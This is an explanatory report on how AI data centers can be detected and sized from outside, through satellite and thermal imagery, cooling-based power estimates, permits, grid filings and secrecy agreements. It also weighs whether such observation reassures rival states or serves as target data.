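# The Visibility of AI Data Centers: Reassurance Between Rivals or a List of Targets

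## What can be observed at an AI data center and why it matters to rivals

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that houses chips specialized for training or running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. A large site with many buildings is called a campus. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers, which covered 96 of them in late 2026. Their combined power capacity was 19.6 gigawatts (GW), including cooling and other overheads. New York City needs about 11 GW at its peak.

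States care about AI data centers because computing capacity limits what an AI developer can train, and because governments increasingly treat AI as an economic and military asset. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points in particular to competition between the United States and China. A government that fears its rival is pulling ahead will want to know how much capacity the rival has and what it is doing with it, and some of the evidence is visible outdoors.

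### A campus from outside

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is a useful example because its builders have disclosed a lot about it. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment.

The data halls, which hold the chips, are the biggest buildings on the site. Their roofs are flat or gently sloping, and often pale to reflect the sun. On their own, the halls could be mistaken for warehouses, although a warehouse usually has trucks and loading bays along its edges. Analysts identify a data center mainly from the machinery around the halls.

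Most of that machinery is for cooling. Practically all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and AI chips sit very close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of an Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW commonly drawn by a rack in an ordinary data center. Air blown through the room cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows out of the hall to equipment that needs contact with the outside air. At Abilene, this equipment is a set of air-cooled chillers, long boxes that work like refrigerators and have 24 fans each on top. Other sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water and have fewer, larger fans. Both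 types have a recognizable shape and give off a detectable plume of waste heat. One exception is the standard Amazon building, which has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks grow denser.

Rows of plain rectangular units alongside the halls are usually backup generators. They burn diesel to keep billions of dollars of equipment running when the main power supply fails. Operators in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the permit file gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. The permit application for Abilene's first two buildings also includes blueprints.

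The substation steps down high-voltage power from the transmission lines for the site. Abilene has a 200 MW substation and a newer 1 GW one. In the United States, a substation is typically an open gray lot full of transformers and metal frames. In China and the Gulf, it is often inside a building, which makes it harder to recognize. The site's electrical load is also evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the load of a large computing site as high and nearly constant day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far less power after closing time. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same steady load, so it can rule out many kinds of building but can't prove what is inside.

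A small power plant next to one of the Abilene halls uses gas turbines, recognizable by their round exhaust stacks. Developers build such plants mostly to avoid delays in connecting to the grid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that the queues for a connection are long and that at least three of the seven US Stargate sites use on-site gas to get around them. Electricity generated on site does not pass through the public grid's meters, so it is missing from those records, but the stacks, hot exhaust and additional air permit provide other evidence.

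Ordinary details such as parked cars can also be clues. In March 2026, Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI took this as a sign that they were not yet fully running.

### From chips to megawatts

Observers estimate a site's power and convert it to computing capacity, or the reverse. They usually express capacity in terms of the Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in AI data centers in the early 2020s. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) sets out the conversion. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but it shares a server with seven others, plus ordinary processors, memory and fans. The whole server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per H100. Real jobs run at roughly 80% of that rating, or about 1 kW per chip, so ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 MW.

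Other estimates differ mainly in the step at which the calculation stops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, compared with 100 MW under the rule above, because Scher and Thiergart use the server's full rating and Parshall uses its typical power draw.

All of this is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses. Total facility power also includes cooling and losses. At large AI sites, it is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), but the ratio varies with climate and cooling method. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and a projected total of 1.2 GW, a ratio of nearly 1.5. Companies sometimes announce one figure and sometimes the other, which causes much confusion.

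The same Epoch AI article compares a 1 GW site to around a million US homes, which is reasonable as a round number. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* gives the average American household's use as about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or an average of 1.2 kW, so a gigawatt would supply about 830,000 homes. Data centers also tend to average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, so a 1 GW campus would typically use as much power as 500,000 to 670,000 homes.

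To estimate computing capacity from power, an observer also needs to know the type of chip. Capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Abilene, which uses newer Nvidia chips, has an estimated 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, or about 0.8 kW for each. An actual H100 in its server is rated at 1.28 kW. An observer who measured the power perfectly but mistook the chip generation would therefore still get the computing capacity badly wrong.

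### What a picture records

The resolution of a satellite image is the length of ground that one pixel covers. At ten meters, the resolution of the European Union's free Sentinel-2 images, an analyst can date the clearing of land and the appearance of large roofs. At 50 centimeters, the Federation of American Scientists considers the main parts of a campus identifiable. Counting the small fans on a chiller takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters or better. Cooling tower fans are easier to count because they are larger. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes some at a Google site in Nebraska that are 5.5 meters across. A fan that size is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel but about 18 pixels wide at 30 centimeters. Epoch AI uses such counts and measurements to estimate a site's power. Companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell the sharper images to the public for about $15 to several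 hundred dollars per square kilometer.

These optical images record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary photograph does, so they show the outside of buildings and equipment in daylight and clear weather. They are most useful during construction, when the ground changes from month to month. A finished site changes far less, but images can still show hints of activity. In Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, for example, colored smears over the cooling fans indicate that the blades were turning when the satellite passed.

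Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, day and night, and can show which equipment is running. Coarse thermal images have been available for years. In data from Landsat 8, a US government satellite, Friedland (2025) found a data center in Atlanta visibly warmer than the structures around it. Sharper images are new to the market. The British company SatVu (2025) released an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution and reported that it could tell active chillers and transformers from idle ones. SatVu presented this as near-real-time activity, but according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image most likely dates from 2023, before the satellite failed. The satellite's replacement, HotSat-2, was launched on 30 March 2026, and its entry in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite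 database, *HOTSAT-2*, lists it as operational. The online image marketplace UP42 now offers HotSat-2 images with a daily revisit, and the sample on its *SatVu* page shows a data center in Abilene.

The Rockdale site mines bitcoin. Its chillers give off heat much as those at an AI campus do, and an observer cannot tell from the heat what computation produced it.

Governments have had better instruments than these for decades. They are known in arms control as national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another from outside its territory, chiefly satellites and signals interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI more broadly, to any method that a state can use without the other's approval. Its list covers remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence.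 Koopmanschap and Barten note that a satellite needs no approval from the country below it, whereas an aircraft needs access to that country's airspace.

### Reassurance and target data

A rival can put the same picture of a campus to two quite different uses.

Observation can provide reassurance, meaning evidence that a state is not doing what its rival fears. If a government says it has stopped expanding its largest campus, and its rival's satellites show bare ground where the next halls would have gone, the statement becomes somewhat more credible. The formal version is verification, which means checking that a party to an agreement keeps it. There is a precedent for using observation this way. In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory so that neither need fear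 a surprise attack. The Soviet leadership rejected it as a cover for spying, and a treaty based on the idea was not signed until 1992.

Rivals can also use what they observe as target data, meaning the location, layout and working state of a site in enough detail to plan an attack on it. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, governments treated even commercial satellite images as target data. US officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using them to aim at American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). In July the European Union began holding back Sentinel images of parts of the Middle East for 24 hours, as InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reported. Analysts also use free images from Sentinel-2 to follow data center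 construction. Not everyone accepts that security is the only reason for such limits. Abdel-Ghani (2026) relays New York Times reporting on American pressure on satellite companies under the headline *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

Whether observation reassures rivals or gives them targets matters most in a confrontation. In strategy, crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Observation could strengthen it by showing each government that the other is not preparing what it fears. Observation could also weaken it if each government knows exactly where the other's most valuable computing is and believes that a first strike would succeed.

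How useful one image is for both reassurance and targeting depends on whether the observer needs to know where the site is, how large it is, or what it is computing.

An attacker mostly needs to know where a data center is. Its location and layout, which the same image shows, are enough to target the campus, and both are already public for the largest American sites. A rough estimate of size is enough to help an attacker choose among targets. What the chips are computing matters mainly to an attacker who wants to halt a particular training run and has to work out which campus hosts it. An attacker who wants to destroy capacity hardly needs this information, since damage to the building stops every job in it.

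The information a treaty partner needs depends on the treaty. Wasil and colleagues distinguish between two violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. To verify a limit on the number or size of data centers, a partner needs answers to the first two questions for every site in the country. Parshall uses the arms-control term "completeness" for this, meaning that all the chips that could train a model are accounted for. A treaty partner therefore needs much more information than an attacker, who can act on one known campus. Even excellent pictures of Abilene don't show whether a covert site, one whose existence or purpose its owner hides, is running somewhere else.

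A limit on training runs adds the third question, whether the known chips are doing what their owner declared. Parshall's companion term for this is "correctness." Pictures from above help very little here because they do not show the chips or the software. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave open who uses it and how much of it they use. Wasil and colleagues conclude that on-site inspections offer more robust reassurance than remote methods, but a state has to agree to let inspectors in, while its rivals can photograph the site from above without permission.

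## What satellite and thermal images show, and how accurately

The most detailed public measurements of AI data centers from above come from Epoch AI, which publishes its formulas and discloses some of its mistakes. Its analysts find a site, confirm that it is a data center, estimate its power from the cooling equipment, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. Each step can introduce errors, and estimating the number of chips also requires information that no image contains.

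### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI hears of most sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then uses satellite images to find the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked over the county in Google Earth. They noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Another search, for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

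To confirm that a site is a data center, the analysts look for outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation. A factory might have any one of these, but the combination is distinctive.

The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about finding sites this way. According to its study, even very large data centers may look too generic to identify without a lead, and a substation next to a hall may serve some other business. The Madison County case doesn't really contradict this, because the analysts knew the county, the company and what its buildings looked like. Finding an unreported site in a large country is much harder.

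Software could do part of that search. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier that tries to tell data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

A threshold near 10 MW makes physical sense because cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10 MW facility fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. A 1 MW data center can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or hotel, so its cooling equipment doesn't distinguish it from those buildings.

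Four misses are still very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. A high detection rate doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag. Over a whole country, even a low rate of false alarms would leave analysts with many buildings to check by hand.

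### How much of the world's capacity is on the map

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its database covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the estimate had risen to 44%, from 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

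Coverage roughly tripled in a year, while the world's stock of chips was also growing. The remaining capacity isn't necessarily hard to see, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, prioritizes the largest ones, and has concentrated on the United States. But it does expect to miss some obscure sites, and notes that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant share.

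For a treaty partner trying to account for every chip, the interval implies that the database is missing between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity.

### From fans to megawatts

To estimate power, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models to them. The models predict how much heat a unit can remove from features that are visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

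IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI uses peak PUE because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Unless it has better information about a site, it assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

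Epoch AI's example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which provides a check on the estimate from the image. The industry's rule of thumb is three gallons per minute per cooling tower ton, so the towers are rated at 48,160 tons. One ton is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts, so the total is 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the image estimate.

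This close match confirms only the capacity of the towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building at the same site. With a PUE of 1.2, total facility power is about 95 MW per building, less than half of what the towers can apparently remove. According to Epoch AI's general method, cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total facility power, but here it is far above both. Spare towers and a margin for the hottest days may explain part of the gap, but the entry gives no reason for it. An observer who applied only the first formula to the towers would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

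### From megawatts to chips

A third formula gives the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and has a server overhead of about 1.82, so multiplying its rating by both overheads gives about 1.45 kW per chip. At that rate, a site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 69,000 H100s. The simpler rule of 1 kW per chip would give 100,000, because it uses typical power draw and leaves out equipment outside the server.

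To use the formula, an analyst has to know which chip the data center uses. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the chip from the owner and the date, using its estimates of what each company has bought and assuming a three-month delay between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

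At Omaha, this assumption matters more than anything visible in the images. The figures below are the differences between successive totals in Epoch AI's entry.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
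| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The third building has the same estimated power as the first but nearly three times the computing capacity. The fifth has about ten times the first's capacity. An operator could also replace the chips in the first building with newer ones, and the outside might look the same.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true figure. In other cases, it had a reference value to compare with, such as an IT power figure calculated from the number of chips, and the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that value. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

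That range probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the same reference data. Models usually do better on the data used to tune them than on new cases, and some of the reference values are estimates. Epoch AI's broader figure is a safer guide. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would usually be between about 71 and 140 MW.

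These figures depend on the analyst identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI used its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers. This mistake was large enough to notice, but one that inflated the estimate by half might not have been.

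The cooling model does not apply to Amazon's standard buildings, which lack visible fans. Analysts can recognize these buildings in satellite images by their shape, as they did in Mississippi, but need other evidence to estimate their power.

Epoch AI makes better estimates when it can compare several kinds of evidence. For each building at Stargate Abilene, it had six estimates of total facility power, some from its models and some from direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

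The Federation of American Scientists looked at a harder case, the Colossus data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The site uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates of its power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. That range is too wide to be much help in checking a limit of, say, 350 MW.

The estimate of substation capacity at Colossus was closer. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image that listed one planned substation at 150 MW. A later image showed another of about the same size, and the federation's analyst inferred that it too could supply about 150 MW. The utility's figures were 142 MW for the first and 150 MW for the second. The inference worked because the utility had already disclosed the capacity of a similar substation next door.

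### Checking what owners say

Images are most reliable for showing whether something exists yet. The federation's other case was a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the company Khazna announced in October 2024, with 20 planned data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. Even at ten meters per pixel, the image shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth.

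On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and large areas of bare ground remained to the east. Images from May and June, after the announcement, show the foundation work still going on. What appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion around August, when part of the main building was still bare foundation. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

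Khazna first promised an operating site within 15 months, by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months. In the April announcement, it moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

A count of gas turbines at Colossus revealed a more serious discrepancy. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 on the site by April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines that the authorities had approved by then. The count of 35 came from a specially commissioned flight, which a foreign government could not easily arrange, but a satellite image would also have been good enough, according to the study.

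Images can also show that building has stopped. Epoch AI's images of the second phase at Fairwater show that Microsoft paused construction there in January 2025.

### What heat adds

Thermal images could help date when a finished building starts up. Epoch AI already uses some drone thermal images to judge whether a site is operating. The federation's study leaves thermal images from satellites to future research.

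The best-known satellite example is SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, released on December 16, 2025. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms.

The Rockdale image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it, not the near-real-time view that the company advertised. Until then, SatVu had put only one satellite in orbit, HotSat-1. The European Space Agency (ESA) gives its working life as June to December 2023, and UP42 lists the same months for the images in its archive. The BBC reported at the time (*HotSat-1*) that the camera had stopped working six months after launch. The image therefore shows which equipment was warm at one moment in 2023.

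HotSat-1 could detect temperature differences of about 2°C. Its 3.5-meter pixels were fine enough to separate one block of equipment from another, but not to show individual fans clearly. It achieved that resolution only when looking straight down. At an angle of 45 degrees, the pixels grew to 6.8 meters. The satellite could see the same place every day only by using angles that steep, so a customer could not get daily images at the sharpest resolution.

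SatVu goes further in its marketing piece *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, which tells investors that the company's images can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before a public announcement, and that its monitoring works in any weather. Such early detection is plausible, since a data center can't run without shedding heat. The claim about weather is doubtful, because thick cloud blocks the infrared wavelengths that HotSat-1 recorded.

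A thermal image also doesn't translate directly into megawatts. The heat leaving a chiller depends on both how warm the air is and how much of it the fans move, but the image records only temperature. SatVu's Rockdale release contains no electricity readings to compare with the heat pattern. The public evidence so far supports using thermal images to tell working equipment from idle equipment, but not to measure how much power it uses.

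### Reading a Chinese site from outside

Most of the examples so far come from the United States, where companies, utilities and local authorities disclose a great deal. A site in a country that discloses less is a better test for rivalry between states. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

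The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings. In an image from August 18, 2026, the two South buildings have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. Of two North buildings, one has three towers and a few small chillers, and the other has no visible cooling equipment. Neither zone had changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that more cooling equipment was still to be delivered to the North zone. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out of the estimate. For the remaining four buildings, which have dense cooling, the cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power.

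They then had to decide which of the four were running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, spinning fans left colored smears like those at Meta's Eagle Mountain, because a satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment.

A data center building can be structurally complete more than a year before it operates, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers. In March 2026 the towers were in place, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026, based on the ghosts on the fans and the cars parked in front. The images were not enough for Building 2, so Epoch AI relied on a local government notice that a completion filing had gone through around September 23, 2026. It added three months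 for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in December.

Estimating power from cooling also overstates how much of the campus is in use. Epoch AI's directory gives 216 MW rather than 286 MW for the same four buildings, because it multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district. That rate comes from a report rather than an image and covers the whole district, so it may be wrong for Huawei's buildings. The three buildings already running account for 170 MW.

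Using sales estimates and allowing four months between sale and installation, Cottier and Bye calculated that the running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. The total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That would mean the site used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for Huawei's flagship campus. They had no published figure for the site's actual power or chip count to test the result against.

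The upper end of that interval is nearly four times the lower end, but Horinger is far smaller than the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at either end. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and it would still be about eight times as large if Horinger's true figure were 141,000. Even this rough estimate could give some comfort to an American official worried that Horinger had overtaken the largest American campus.

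This reassurance applies only to Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found two that are probably as large or slightly larger. One is a 221 MW campus in the same region, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### The chips stay out of sight

In late 2024, before most of this work, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, their reason was that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are all difficult to determine from an image. In its study, the federation accepts that images can't show the chips inside a building, but defends using them to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity.

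Evidence since then has weakened the objection about power. Estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is close enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 500 MW one. But these are estimates of capacity, and Heim and Pilz's point was about consumption. Omaha's towers can apparently remove more than twice as much heat as the building produces, and the capacity figure for Horinger had to be corrected for empty racks. Colored ghosts show that a fan is turning but, according to the federation's study, not how fast, so an image can't distinguish a half-loaded hall from a full one.

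Heim and Pilz were right that images cannot show the type of chip, and better images would not change that. Every chip estimate described here depends on a disclosure or on knowing what the owner has bought. This works well for companies that buy openly but would work badly for an owner with a secret supply. If Horinger's 170 MW powered chips as efficient as those at Abilene, the site would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, but its roofs would look the same. The estimates also risk circular reasoning, because some of Epoch AI's figures for chip ownership come from its own analysis of data centers. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by using only ownership data that has independent sources.

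Estimates of the number of chips depend on estimates of both power and chip type, so they carry the errors of both. The federation's study suggests that images taken during construction, before the roof covers the foundations, could show how many rows of racks the builders have planned for. Such images would give an idea of the space available for chips, though the operator could leave the racks half empty or fill them with something else.

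Which company uses a data center is often a guess too. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative," and it notes that rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

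## What permits, grid filings and electricity measurements show

Public records in the United States often show who owns a data center and when it will open, which a satellite image cannot. A developer has to apply to several authorities before it can build and power a large data center, and many of these applications become public.

### What each record discloses

An air permit covers equipment that burns fuel. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) publishes short notices of permit applications, including some for Stargate Abilene. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* names the developer, Crusoe, and states that the new equipment will generate electricity for the data center's own use. It gives the site's exact coordinates and how many tons of each pollutant the equipment would emit per year. Another TCEQ notice lists five gas turbines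 of 34.1 MW each and their backup fuel.

Permits for backup generators can also indicate a site's peak power, because operators often buy enough generators to carry the whole load. However, Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

Texas also registers building projects to check that they are accessible to people with disabilities. For Abilene's third building, the state Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (TDLR, 2025) gives the project name "Project Plaid," the street address, the owner, the planned dates and a floor area of 484,960 square feet, or about 45,000 square meters. It lists the tenant as "Not Assigned" and the cost as $292 million. That cost evidently excludes the chips, since Epoch AI puts the first building at $3.9 billion with its equipment.

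Developers file grid interconnection requests for a connection of a certain size by a certain date, but the public mostly sees totals. ERCOT (2026), which runs the grid in most of Texas, was tracking requests for about 474 GW in June 2026, and about 90% of that was for data centers. The data center requests total more than 20 times the capacity of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, so developers are unlikely to build most of what they requested. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that industry experts suspect companies of filing many requests at once and waiting to see which succeeds, so a single request is weak evidence that a site will exist.

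A utility may also have to disclose a large new customer when it plans power lines. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes East Kentucky Power Cooperative records about a customer who wanted enough transmission for a 2.2 GW data center by 2031. The records gave the size of the load but did not name the customer.

Tax agreements describe a developer's investment because local governments reduce property taxes in return for it. One gives a gross power capacity of 200 MW, according to The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County*. The agreement Haskell County, Texas, signed in June 2026 lists servers, racks, backup generators and on-site generation among the property it covers.

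Tax filings can reveal a data center project before construction begins. In August 2024, Crusoe gave Armstrong County, Texas, documents for its Goodnight campus. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found that the building designs in them matched those of the Stargate project. Construction began nine months after the filing, and Google did not announce its plans for the county until November 2025.

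The table compares how far in advance some of these records appeared. The figure for Texas grid requests comes from Henry's *Large Load Update*, and the air permit forms come from TCEQ (2025).

| Record | Date | Later milestone | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility records, Mason County, Kentucky | July 2025 | 2.2 GW load by 2031 | About six years |
| Grid requests across Texas | Late 2025 | Most aim to start by the second quarter of 2028 | About two and a half years |
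| Tax filing, Goodnight | August 2024 | First phase due in 2027 | More than two years |
| State building record, Abilene's third building | February 2025 | Estimated to be running in May 2026 | 15 months |
| Air permit forms, Abilene | January 2025 | First building running in September 2025 | Eight months |

These are planned dates, and developers change them. Crusoe later amended the Goodnight filings to add gas turbines and batteries. According to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*, the amended filings left out other project details, which may mean the design was changing again.

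### Checking the records against each other at Abilene

Abilene has enough public evidence to check different kinds of evidence against each other. Epoch AI based its figure of 147 MW of total facility power per building on six estimates, which differ by as much as 37%.

The substations fit that choice, since eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW and the two substations have a combined capacity of 1,200 MW. Oracle's figures also fit. On an earnings call in September 2026, an Oracle executive said six delivered buildings totaled 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matches the IT power per building that Crusoe had already reported. Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project and may have used the same design figure, so the match is limited evidence.

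It was harder to tell when the buildings had started running. The state record gave March 21, 2026, as the third building's completion date, and the third and fourth buildings appeared complete in an image from three days later. Epoch AI had expected four buildings, with about 600 MW of total facility power, to be running at the start of April. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts that at about 300 MW of total facility power and records that the analysts went back to counting only the first two buildings as running. Their estimate of running capacity had been twice the actual figure, although their figure for each building's power agreed with Oracle's.

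Epoch AI now allows more time between a filed completion date and operation. In July 2026, when it updated its entry for a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, state records already gave completion dates in April and May 2028 for two buildings. Epoch AI added six months to each date for installing and testing equipment.

### Secrecy agreements and missing names

Developers often keep their names out of the early records. Kainz, reporting for NBC News, reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which hold property or file papers for an undisclosed owner. A university study in Virginia found NDAs in 25 of 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers.

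In Arkansas, a Delaware company called Willowbend Capital applied for permits on Google's behalf, and Google's name did not appear in the public filings, according to Quartz (2026). Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that Meta required everyone who negotiated over its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to sign Meta's NDA first. Some states also protect this information by law. In Kentucky, records about where a business may locate are exempt from disclosure until the business's interest becomes public, and officials used that exemption to refuse requests from a resident and from NBC News.

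The companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. At an industry conference covered by Bisnow, a data center manager at Visa said the price of land rises sharply once the seller knows who is buying, and an Oracle representative suggested that secrecy belongs to the earliest stages. Those stages can still be long. Wisconsin Watch found that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, kept a 520-acre Meta project hidden for more than a year.

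This kind of secrecy mostly just delays a foreign intelligence agency, because an NDA does not hide cleared land or a row of chillers. Hiding the owner's name can matter more, because analysts often infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases. Someone who knew only that Willowbend Capital had a building in Arkansas would have had no reason to expect it to contain Google's TPUs.

Some local governments have begun to restrict NDAs. According to the AI Now Institute, officials in Big Rapids Township, Michigan, may not sign them on matters of public interest, and in Pima County, Arizona, they expire 90 days before a vote. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* reports that Microsoft is also moving away from NDAs.

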